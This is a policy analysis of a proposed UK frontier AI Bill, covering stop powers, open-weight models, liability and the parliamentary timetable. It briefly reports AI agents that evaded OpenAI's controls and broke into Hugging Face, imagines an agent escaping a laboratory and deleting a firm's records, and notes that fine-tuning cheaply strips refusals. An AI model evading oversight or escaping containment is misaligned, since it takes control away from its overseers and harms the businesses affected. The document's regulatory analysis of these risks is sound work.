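| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Unlimited fine and two years in prison | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher |

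A power that combined the HSE's speed with court supervision of longer orders would suit frontier AI. For example, the regulator might be able to suspend a model for 14 days but need a tribunal's permission to extend the suspension. The Competition Appeal Tribunal, which already hears challenges to decisions by Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority, could take these cases if it recruited members who understood AI. It would have to hear some evidence about weapons in private.

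The regulator could restrict one ability, limit access to vetted customers or make the developer return customers to an earlier version, instead of switching off the whole model. When Fable's filters block a request, Anthropic already sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The US government let some American organisations use Mythos again four days before it lifted the remaining controls. Hospitals and emergency services should get notice of an order wherever possible, or permission to keep using a service while they find a replacement.

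Penalties must be large enough that a developer cannot treat them as a cost of launching early. For a company with £20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be £600 million at the EU's rate and £2 billion at Ofcom's. If an illegal launch brought in £100 million a week, the company could cover the smaller fine in six weeks. The Bill could add a daily penalty until the company complies, and make it a crime for a director to knowingly defy an order.

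### Blocking a foreign service

Suppose a developer in California with no British office sells a frontier model online, and the regulator orders it to stop serving the UK. The developer could comply within hours, because blocking a country is much easier than checking each customer's nationality. Many AI companies already restrict their services by location. If the developer refused, the regulator could ask a court to order British internet providers to block the website and to order app stores to remove the app.

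Some people would get around the block. When websites began checking the ages of British visitors under the Online Safety Act in July 2025, apps that disguise a user's location rose to the top of Apple's UK download chart. Businesses could also keep using the model without knowing it. A clinic might use software from an American supplier that sends its requests to the model from a server in Virginia, where a British internet provider could not block them. The order would therefore also have to bind British businesses that use or resell the model. Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to other developers' models, and they do so much business in Britain that they would be unlikely to ignore a court.

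The Bill should define "supply" to include remote access. The Next Web reports that export lawyers told Reuters the American order against Anthropic had an uncertain legal basis because customers use the models remotely and nothing physically leaves the country.

A successful block would keep an unreliable agent out of British banks and make it harder for people in Britain to misuse the model. But it would not stop a criminal abroad from using the same model to attack a British hospital, or an agent from escaping from a laboratory in San Francisco. To prevent those, the order would have to make the developer withdraw or contain the model everywhere, and Britain has little power to demand that because its market is small.

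Blocking a model in Britain could leave the country less secure if attackers elsewhere kept the model while British defenders lost it. More than 80 cyber security leaders made a related argument against the American restrictions, which they said hampered efforts to find and fix software flaws. A UK block should normally exempt vetted defenders. It would make most sense where the danger came from using the model inside Britain, or as a short measure while other governments decided whether to join.

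### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A stop order against a closed model works because the developer controls the computers that run it. An order against an open-weight model would have to come before the first downloads. The 1,000 gigabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model take about 22 hours to download on a 100-megabit home connection. A data centre might have a ten-gigabit connection, which would cut that to about 13 minutes, so a regulator that acted on the afternoon of publication would probably be too late.

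The best open-weight models catch up with the leading closed ones in only a few months, according to *Beyond the binary*, a paper from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months. If that gap still holds, and the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every five months, the best open-weight models can handle tasks between a third and just over half as long as the best closed models can. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable on Amazon's example, but this does not mean that the gap has closed, because Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model also matched Fable on the exploit.

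If a closed model turns out to be able to help an amateur make a dangerous virus, officials have perhaps half a year to prepare before an open-weight model can do the same. Stopping the closed model alone would only delay the danger, but officials could use that time to strengthen other protections, such as checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA.

Safeguards do not solve the problem, because someone who holds the weights can remove many of them. Further training can undo a model's refusal of dangerous requests, often at low cost, and a separate filter on the developer's servers has no effect on copies that users run elsewhere. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, also warned that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove.

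Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including researchers from AISI, removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models then resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, and their other abilities were not noticeably worse. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The approach is harder to apply to hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair it.

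### The case for openness

The American restrictions are a good argument for open-weight models. British users could still use Kimi throughout the 18 days when they could not use Fable, and no government could have taken away copies they had already downloaded. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. It can also keep using a version it has tested for as long as it likes. Universities can study how such a model works without asking a company for permission.

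Moez Draief told a House of Lords committee that openness lets many people examine and test AI models, and compared this with open-source web browsers, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. The analogy works well for finding faults but less well for fixing them. When volunteers find a flaw in a browser, its maker can send an update to most users. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants to keep the dangerous one can do so.

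The Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned ministers against policies that would limit open-source AI development or shut out smaller companies, as a speaker recalled in the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). The committee also wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. These positions are compatible if the tests apply only to the most capable models, because most open-weight models are far less capable and developers could publish them as freely as before.

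### What a law can still do

For the few models that need a test, the regulator should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models in a similar way before publishing them in August 2025. It trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model and added little to what other open-weight models could already do in biology. A Bill could require this kind of test and have an independent body repeat it. If the altered model crossed a statutory danger level, the developer could still sell access to the original model with safeguards but could not publish its weights.

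The developer could also release a model in stages. It might first offer access through its own servers for a few months, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if neither stage revealed a serious danger. The Centre for Future Generations favours a tiered approach, based on demonstrated safety and the risks of each context. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while watching for misuse. But AI advances quickly, and an open-weight model that is already behind its closed competitors could lose much of its commercial value in a few months. A fixed deadline for the regulator's decision would help limit the delay.

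These rules would bind Google DeepMind and any other developer with a substantial British business. A Chinese company without one could publish its weights anyway, so the law would have to cover whoever makes the model available in Britain. It could require a website that hosts models to check whether a new frontier model had passed its tests before offering it to British users, and to remove it quickly if the regulator found it dangerous. The site could recognise exact copies automatically by their digital fingerprints. However, even a small change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so the site would also need to investigate reports of altered versions.

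Controls on cloud companies are more promising, because the largest models are expensive to run. A model whose weights take up 1,000 gigabytes needs a server with around eight high-end AI chips, which costs far more than most people or small businesses can afford, so they usually rent access instead. If cloud companies serving British customers had to stop offering a banned model, many ordinary users would lose it, although a hostile state or a well-funded criminal group could still buy its own server. This control would not stop people from running smaller models on a laptop.

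Businesses and public bodies that run an open-weight model themselves should have to record which version they use and stop using it if the regulator orders them to. Ministers could start by using the Procurement Act, which Narayan cited, to keep untested models out of public services.

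## Making someone answerable for harm

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists inadequate liability and redress as its ninth gap. Liability determines who must pay for harm, and redress is what the injured person gets, such as compensation or a fresh decision. Stopping a dangerous model does not compensate the people it has already harmed. Apart from rules on self-driving vehicles, the UK has no statute on liability for AI, so claimants rely on laws that Parliament and the courts made for other purposes.

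### How a claim works today

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on accidental harm from AI. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, concluded that existing law can deal with most cases. It does not bind judges, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

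Someone who bought an AI product can sue the seller for breach of contract. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), contracts will remain the main way for companies to divide the risk, so the outcome often depends on which company had more bargaining power. Consumers have more protection because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content they pay for to be of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose, whatever the seller's terms say. People who use a free chatbot get much less protection, and people who aren't party to a contract can rarely enforce it.

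They would normally have to sue for negligence instead. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and so caused a foreseeable loss. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the maker of a specialised tool may owe this duty to the people the tool's errors could hurt. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model probably does not, because it can rarely foresee each use.

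The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes the producer of a defective product liable for death, injury or more than £275 of damage to private property, without proof of negligence. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. But the Act covers only "goods", and the taskforce thinks this generally includes AI only when it is part of a physical product. On that reading, the Act would cover a faulty model in a car but not the same model on a website.

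Data protection law lets people claim compensation, including for distress, when an organisation misuses their personal data. But large group claims are difficult. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), which concerned an earlier version of the law, the Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users because it did not show what damage each of them had suffered.

### A missed tumour, from scan to judgment

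Suppose an NHS trust uses an online tool to check chest scans. A small British company built the tool on an American developer's general-purpose model. The tool marks a patient's scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and 14 months later doctors find a tumour that was visible on the scan. The patient's losses come to £600,000.

She has no contract with anyone involved, since NHS treatment does not create one, and the 1987 Act does not help because the tool is pure software. If the radiologist followed accepted practice, a claim that he was careless will probably fail too. Her best claim is against the trust. A hospital has a duty to its patients that it cannot hand to a contractor, and the taskforce thinks the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it took every reasonable step itself. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce added this point after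 consultation.

She still has to prove that the tool was at fault. If it misses five tumours in every 100, while radiologists working alone miss ten, a single missed tumour proves little. She needs evidence that the tool did worse on patients like her, or that the company skipped an important test. That evidence is in the company's files, and the company may have replaced the version that read her scan. Courts can draw conclusions against a defendant that failed to keep records, but here the defendant is the trust and the missing records belong to its supplier.

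Next she must show that the delay caused her harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake had reduced a cancer patient's chance of long-term recovery from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords awarded nothing for the lost chance, because he would probably not have recovered even with prompt treatment. If prompt treatment would have given the patient in this example a 45% chance of recovery, her claim could fail for the same reason, but at 60% she could receive full compensation.

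Courts have relaxed the rules on causation in some cases, mostly about industrial disease. One exception covers harm to which several careless parties each contributed, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI claims. The patient would still have to show first that those parties were careless.

Suppose she wins £600,000. The trust can ask the tool company to contribute under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only if the company would have been liable to the patient. Even then, the trust's contract with the company may cap the company's share at £100,000. The company's contract with the American developer might cap the developer's share at the £20,000 it received in fees. The NHS would then pay £500,000, the small company £80,000 and the developer £20,000, about 3% of the total. English courts can strike out some unreasonable caps in contracts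 between businesses, but generally not when foreign law governs the contract.

A&O Shearman calls companies like the toolmaker the "squeezed middle", because customers can hold them liable for faults their own suppliers will not pay for. The Joint Committee on Human Rights raises a similar concern about the position of deployers such as the trust.

A victim with no link to the developer is in a worse position. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and deleted the records of a wholesaler in Leeds, costing it £2 million, the wholesaler would have no contract to rely on, and the 1987 Act would not cover its business property. English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss, and the law is unsettled on whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The taskforce accepts that a developer might be liable for creating a "source of danger" without suitable safeguards,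 but expects such cases to be rare. It also thinks courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous agents unless the law develops. The taskforce is therefore least confident in existing law for the kind of incident that led MPs to ask for a Bill.

### What the Law Commission proposes

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, is reviewing the 1987 Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) records calls for reform from industry, insurers and consumer groups. Insurers want clearer law partly so that they can price the risks of new technology.

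The consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. According to Law Commission's *Product liability*, the main provisional proposals would:

- treat software and AI systems as products, including those that people download or use online;
- let courts presume that a product was defective when the evidence is exceptionally difficult, unless the defendant proves otherwise;
- make more companies potentially liable, including online marketplaces and the UK representatives of foreign producers;
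- compensate people for destroyed or corrupted data and for damage to property they use for both private and professional purposes.

Under these proposals, the patient could sue the toolmaker without proving negligence. If the records were too poor or too technical to show what went wrong, the court might presume that the tool was defective. The patient might also be able to sue the American developer as the maker of a faulty component. The wholesaler would gain much less, because none of the main proposals extends the Act to purely commercial losses.

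The Commission would keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products. One protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A frontier developer could use it often, because researchers still have no reliable way to find hidden faults in a model. Parliament may want to limit this defence for developers that release a model knowing their tests are inadequate.

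The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government would then have to accept its recommendations and find time for a bill. CMS's *Product liability reform* says Northern Ireland will adopt the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, by 9 December 2026. For a while, patients harmed by a new AI tool may therefore have a stronger claim in Northern Ireland than in England.

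The government also promised in the October Budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). The consultation could help the wholesaler, but ministers have not said whether they are considering compensation for victims, duties on software suppliers or both.

An AI Safety and Security Bill could address evidence without waiting for either review. It could require developers to keep each released version of a model and a log of its important actions, and let a court order them to disclose both. If a developer destroyed the records, the court could presume the fact they would have helped to prove. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's legal exposure, which is plausible if the records show careful work. A careless developer has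 an incentive to record less, so the duty has to be compulsory.

### The committee's five approaches

Compensation is only one part of what the committee wants. Its five approaches would help the patient and the wholesaler in different ways:

| Approach | Existing British example | What it could add in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted rules for known risks | Duties to report data breaches | Test results and incident reports that a claimant could use as evidence |
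| Duty on developers to prevent harm | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | Punishment for a careless developer, and compensation if the Act provides for it |
| Digital rights | Data protection law | Notice that AI read the scan, and a proper human review |
| Criminal offences for misuse | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Very little, because nobody intended the harm |
| International convention | Council of Europe convention on AI, which the UK has signed but not ratified | Help against a developer abroad, if governments agree on it |

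Existing laws already cover much deliberate misuse of AI, so new offences would need to fill the gaps. For example, a person who directs an AI agent to break into a computer commits the same crime as one who does it by hand. Parliament could usefully look at people who remove a model's safeguards and pass it to criminals. They may already be guilty of supplying a tool for hacking or fraud, but those offences do not cover every kind of harm.

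### Two models for a duty to prevent harm

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to do what is reasonably practicable to keep people safe. It also requires those who design or manufacture equipment for use at work to test it and make it safe, as far as is reasonably practicable, which is close to what the committee wants from AI developers. In 2008 the House of Lords held that prosecutors usually need only prove that an employer exposed people to a real risk. The employer must then prove that it did what was reasonably practicable to prevent it. This approach would suit AI, because an inspector may be able to prove that a model was dangerous without knowing exactly why.

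Courts have also applied the duty to situations that Parliament probably did not have in mind. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under the 1974 Act over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for a terrorist. Deaths at work have fallen from 651 employees in 1974 to 124 workers in the year to March 2025, according to the Health and Safety Executive, though some of that fall reflects the decline of mining and heavy industry rather than the Act. The Act covers only health and safety, so it would not apply to the wholesaler's financial loss.

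The Online Safety Act 2023 is more prescriptive. Online services must assess the risks of illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce them. Ofcom publishes codes of practice, and the law treats a company that follows the relevant code as having complied. Companies like this certainty, but it gives them little reason to do more than the code requires. Under the 1974 Act, by contrast, if a company ignores an official code, a court will presume a breach unless the company shows that it met the duty by other means. The 1974 Act's approach is better for frontier AI, because a code may be out of date within months.

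The first main safety duties in the 2023 Act began only in March 2025, 17 months after it became law, because Ofcom had to write and consult on the codes. Ofcom now enforces the Act, and in December 2025 it fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million for inadequate age checks. But Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services where users share content, so some AI chatbots fell outside it. A developer's duty should therefore be based on the danger a model creates, whatever kind of service it belongs to, and should apply before the codes are complete.

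Neither Act compensates victims. A breach of the general duties in the 1974 Act gives an injured person no right to sue, and Ofcom does not settle individual complaints. If Parliament copied either model unchanged, the American developer could pay a large fine while the wholesaler got nothing. The Bill would have to let anyone harmed by a breach claim compensation, as the Consumer Protection Act does for breaches of product safety regulations. It should also expressly cover financial loss.

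### Digital rights and their remedies

A duty on developers does not help someone who never learns that an AI system affected them. The committee's summary describes its digital rights framework only as "providing protections and remedies". The Joint Committee on Human Rights has been more specific. It wants organisations to say when and how they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and it wants one public body that people can take their concerns to.

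Some of these rights already exist. When a computer alone makes a significant decision about someone, such as refusing a loan, data protection law entitles that person to information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result. These rules may not apply if an employee glances at the computer's recommendation and clicks "approve". The Joint Committee therefore wants the law to make clear that a "human in the loop" is not enough. The reviewer would at least need the time, knowledge and authority to reach a different answer.

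The Information Commissioner's Office can already follow personal data back to the developer. William Malcolm, one of its officials, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the office's remit extends from training a model to the app on someone's phone. But the office enforces only data protection law, and a model can cause a great deal of harm without any breach of that law.

For many people the most useful remedy would be a new decision. If a faulty system wrongly flags someone for benefit fraud, they need their payments restored quickly, but a court may take a year to award damages. The Bill could let the regulator order an organisation to review every decision the fault affected, so thousands of people would not each have to complain.

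### Where the two committees differ

The Joint Committee's report of 14 September makes 20 formal recommendations. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes the main ones.

| | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Joint Committee on Human Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Mainly frontier developers | Everyone who designs, develops or deploys AI, according to role and risk |
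| Before release | Safety evidence and a statutory right of access for testers | Prior approval for systems with a high risk to human rights |
| Most dangerous systems | Power to stop a particular model | Ban on very powerful AI that risks very serious harm, including by evading human control |
| Other bans | New offences for people who misuse models | Subliminal techniques, emotional inference, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data |
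| Regulator | A body separate from AISI | One independent regulator for all AI |

The committees agree on more than the table shows. Both think that voluntary testing is not enough, that developers should have more responsibility, and that an independent body needs powers to enforce the rules.

They disagree most about the strongest models. The Joint Committee would ban both developing and selling artificial superintelligence that risks widespread and very serious harm. A stop power would instead let a regulator decide based on the evidence about each model. A ban is clearer in principle, but it would need a precise test. A loosely worded ban could cover the model behind the agents that evaded OpenAI's controls and broke into Hugging Face, even though few people would call it a superintelligence. The stop power is easier to defend in court, and Parliament could still add a ban on specific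 acts, such as deliberately training a model to copy itself outside the developer's control.

With a single regulator, people would not have to work out which body handles their case. But individual complaints could crowd out work on frontier AI. The Information Commissioner's Office alone received about 40,000 data protection complaints in 2023–24. If ministers want one body, the Act should give its frontier division a separate budget and its own legal duties.

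One Bill could combine both designs. Its first part could regulate frontier developers, its second could cover high-risk uses and individual rights, and common provisions could deal with evidence, compensation and the regulator. But a Bill this broad could take years to pass. The Online Safety Act took four and a half years from white paper to royal assent, partly because it tried to do so much. A safer plan is to pass the duties on frontier developers first, in a form that lets a later Act give the same regulator wider responsibilities.

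Under that plan, the Joint Committee's supporters would have to trust the government, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline for ministers to reply passed without any commitments. Including the stronger rules on automated decisions in the first Bill would be a reasonable compromise, because those rules build on existing law and an existing regulator.

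### Small firms and large ones

The law firm Freshfields has warned the Law Commission that overly dramatic reforms in favour of claimants would burden businesses and make the UK less attractive for investment and innovation. The objection is strongest for small firms. If insurance and legal advice cost £50,000 a year, they would take 5% of an annual revenue of £1 million but 0.0005% of one of £10 billion. A single judgment like the patient's could also close the smaller company.

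But small firms already fare badly under the present law. The toolmaker paid four times as much as the developer of the underlying model because it was easier to sue and had less power to negotiate. Making the developer answerable for faults in its own model would move some of that cost to a company that can afford it and is better able to fix the faults.

But large suppliers may respond to liability by refusing to sell. In the United States, patients with faulty medical implants began suing the chemical companies that supplied the materials. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's *How Does Product Liability Risk Affect Innovation?* found that some large suppliers then left the market and that new implant patents fell by about a third compared with those for other medical devices. An AI developer facing unlimited claims from hospitals might likewise forbid medical uses of its model. Losing access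 to the model would hurt a company that builds medical tools with it more than any insurance bill. Developers should therefore be liable for faults in the model itself but not for every mistake a customer makes with it.

*AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, considers two alternatives to ordinary lawsuits over AI agents. One gives companies immunity if they accept audits and disclose more about their work. The other pays victims from a compensation scheme regardless of who was at fault. Immunity might encourage openness, but on its own it would leave the patient with nothing. A compensation scheme would pay her quickly, but it would weaken companies' incentive to be careful unless those with worse records paid more into it.

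Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already provides quick payment to victims of self-driving car accidents. The insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. A similar rule for frontier developers would help the wholesaler in Leeds, because developers would have to carry insurance and the wholesaler could claim against the insurer in Britain.

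Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because their products can injure people just as badly. The EU's new directive instead keeps a small software company liable to the victim, but lets a larger manufacturer that uses its software agree not to recover the compensation from it.

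## Getting the Bill through Parliament and agreed abroad

Developers will have none of these duties until ministers sponsor a Bill and both Houses pass it. Andy Burnham has indicated that countries should agree on principles before Britain writes its own AI law. Waiting for that agreement could leave too little time to pass a Bill before this Parliament dissolves, which it must do by 9 July 2029.

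### From the government's reply to a King's Speech

Ministers are due to reply to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee by about 18 January 2027. They had the same two months to answer the Joint Committee on Human Rights' September report, and replied on 20 November, six days late. In that reply they emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The same answer to Byrne's committee would in effect be a refusal, because no existing regulator is responsible for how developers train or release frontier models. But ministers gave that answer ten days before Burnham gave MPs a much starker warning about AI, so the January reply should show whether policy has changed too.

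Even a favourable reply would not guarantee a Bill. Each parliamentary session opens with a King's Speech, and departments compete for places in the government's programme for that session. The current session began in May 2026 and sessions usually last about a year, so the next one could open in spring or summer 2027. But ministers have not announced a date, and the previous session lasted nearly two years. If this one did too, the next King's Speech would not come until early 2028.

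Officials would have to settle the main policy choices before then, because the government's specialist drafters work from a department's instructions. The new Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, could at least decide whether the Cabinet Office or the business department sponsors the Bill. A public consultation often takes about 12 weeks. To introduce a Bill in June 2027, ministers would need to consult between February and April, which leaves little time to design a new regulator.

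Some peers want a slower start. In a Lords debate on 4 June, the Liberal Democrat Lord McNally suggested that a committee of both Houses take evidence on the proposals first, as one did before the Communications Act 2003. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, preferred a commission like Mary Warnock's inquiry into human embryology (Hansard, 2026). That inquiry began in 1982, and Parliament did not pass the resulting Act until 1990. A joint committee could examine a draft Bill in a few months, so McNally's idea suits frontier AI much better.

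### How long Parliament would need

In each House, members debate a Bill's general principles at second reading, examine its clauses in committee and can amend it again before a final vote. The two Houses then exchange amendments until they agree on a text. A Bill that is unfinished when the session ends normally lapses, but ministers can ask the House to carry it over, as they did for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Westminster Brief.

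That Bill has been in Parliament for almost 13 months. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which also gave a regulator new powers over large technology companies, took 13 months from introduction to royal assent. Its main powers over them took effect about seven months later. The first main duties under the Online Safety Act began 17 months after it received royal assent.

If an AI Bill entered Parliament in June 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would become law in July 2028 and its main duties would start between February and December 2029. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete kept doubling every five months, it would be about 37 times its current level by February 2029. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a drafter should assume that any list of dangerous abilities written today will be out of date by then.

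Parliament can move much faster in an emergency. It passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day, Saturday 12 April 2025, so that ministers could keep the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running. Ministers could have ready a short Bill containing only a temporary power to stop an AI model. MPs would have almost no time to examine it on the day, which is a good reason to publish the text beforehand.

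The House of Lords, where no party has a majority, could delay the Bill. But by convention, peers do not reject a government Bill that carries out a manifesto promise, and Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. A Bill limited to those companies would have a strong claim to this protection, but the claim would be weaker if the Bill put duties on every business using AI.

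### Where earlier proposals stopped

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has taken an AI Bill further than any minister. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, introduced in November 2023, would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps between them. It would also have required businesses to let accredited auditors examine their AI systems. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but the general election came before MPs could debate it. Holmes introduced a new version in March 2025, but it also failed to become law before the session ended.

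Holmes's Bill would have helped people who encounter AI in many parts of life, such as job applicants rejected by an automated system. It would have done less about frontier developers, because it contained no power to stop a model. It also lacked government support, and private members' Bills get very little time in the Commons. By June 2026 Holmes was using a one-hour debate to ask ministers about the case for a Bill.

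Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, got less far with a narrower Bill. It would have made AISI an independent statutory body that tests models and advises government and Parliament, but it did not win debating time in the ballot. He told the Lords in June that a future government hostile to AI regulation could otherwise repurpose AISI or close it overnight. His Bill would have protected AISI but left companies free to refuse it access.

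The campaign group ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a draft law that would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems. MPs can use the draft to see how a ban might be worded, but Parliament cannot consider it until a member introduces it.

In March 2025, Chi Onwurah suggested that ministers might be delaying the planned frontier AI law to align themselves with the Trump administration (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). Keir Starmer's government later dropped the plan. Burnham also has to deal with Trump as president.

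Lord Harper asked in the June debate why ministers had changed their approach. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, repeated the case for regulating AI at the point of use. Holmes then asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator. The training of frontier models is one such field, and the reasons Lloyd gave, as recorded in Hansard, did not address it.

### What Burnham told MPs

By September, ministers had become less definite. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which neither promises a Bill nor rules one out.

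Burnham went further at the Liaison Committee on 30 November, after AISI's letter about the pace of AI development and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined (Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Some of that increase may reflect better detection or greater willingness to report, but it is still a reason to worry about how long a new law would take.

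He proposed four principles:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency:** developers disclose the risks they know about and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- **AI for good:** the technology benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

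Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed much of his committee's report. Burnham credited them to conversations with AI companies, AISI and other leaders. Byrne then asked whether the companies would accept the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. That support is politically useful, but a company that wants intervention can still resist a particular inspection.

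When MPs asked about a dedicated AI Bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. He said the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill offered ways to add requirements, but accepted that it did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. Business Quarter reports that the government has set no timetable for a separate AI law.

### The four principles against the ten gaps

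Burnham's principles fully match two of the committee's ten gaps, partly match five and leave out three.

| Gap | Do the principles address it? | What could ministers do without a new Act? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harms and acceptable risk | No. Human control is an aim, without a limit on risk | Publish thresholds as government policy |
| 2. Statutory access to models | Partly. Verification requires access, but Burnham proposed no legal power | Negotiate agreements that companies could still leave |
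| 3. Independent verification | Yes | Offer AISI's services and ask companies to publish the results |
| 4. Training, internal use and containment | Partly, through control and experts inside laboratories | Agree voluntary standards and visits |
| 5. Safety evidence before release | Partly. Developers would disclose risks, but release would not depend on it | Demand evidence before public bodies buy a model |
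| 6. Incident reporting | Yes | Accept voluntary reports, and use the Cyber Bill for the companies it covers |
| 7. Power to stop a model | Partly. People should be able to intervene, but no authority gets a power to order it | Ask a developer to pause |
| 8. Irreversible releases | Partly, through keeping models from bad actors | Keep untested open-weight models out of public services |
| 9. Liability and redress | No | Very little beyond waiting for court decisions |
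| 10. Whistleblowers | No | Add AISI by order to the bodies that can receive protected disclosures |

Most of the measures in the last column need a developer's cooperation, which can end quickly, as Anthropic showed in September by refusing to submit a model for testing. The exceptions are public purchasing and the whistleblower order, which ministers control directly.

The Prime Minister's Office said Burnham had "asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible". The committee wants powers to use when companies don't do what they are asked. A government that accepted all four principles could therefore still reject most of the committee's recommendations.

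### Reactions to the committee's report

Few industry bodies, campaign groups or researchers appear to have responded to the report by name in the first two and a half weeks after publication. Burnham's announcement soon drew attention away from it. Most of what supporters and opponents of a Bill have said either predates the report or concerns a different proposal.

PoliticsHome's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026) reports that on 4 December Onwurah called for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption. Two Labour committee chairs now want the government to act. Testing frontier models would only partly address Onwurah's concern, because banks and public services would also need to replace any encryption that AI could break.

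The opposition parties had set out some of their views in the June debate. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, accused Labour of abandoning its manifesto promise without explanation. He cited an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. That is strong support for the idea, but a poll cannot show whether people would accept getting new models later in exchange.

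The Conservatives disagreed among themselves. Holmes wanted a law covering every sector. Harper also favoured a short law, but one that left the work to existing regulators. Lord Markham accepted that some uses of AI, such as help with biological weapons, need controls, but he opposed a single regulator for all fields. Lord Young of Acton feared that compliance costs would protect large companies from new competitors. All four spoke before the committee made its proposal.

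Labour peers also pressed their own government. Baroness Alexander asked whether it would regulate AI during development and require testing before deployment. Lord Watson said more than 100 members of both Houses had joined a ControlAI campaign for binding rules on the most powerful models. These members could form the core of a cross-party majority, although some would probably want a ban on superintelligence and consider a stop power too weak.

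### The Manchester Compact and a convention

Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when he hosts their summit in November 2027. In September he had promised to seek a global agreement and presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, citing Politico). He also argued that governments, not technology companies, must make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*).

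The four principles are the starting point for the talks. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before this month's G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Shared standards could be the most practical part of the plan, because a developer could prepare one set of evidence for all the governments that accepted the same tests.

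In its call for evidence, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee aims for a global convention, a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. This would be stronger than a G20 declaration, which is a political promise that no court enforces. The committee treats Britain's G20 presidency as a "window of opportunity", but the window is short. Governments took about two years to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, and Britain has still not ratified it more than two years after signing.

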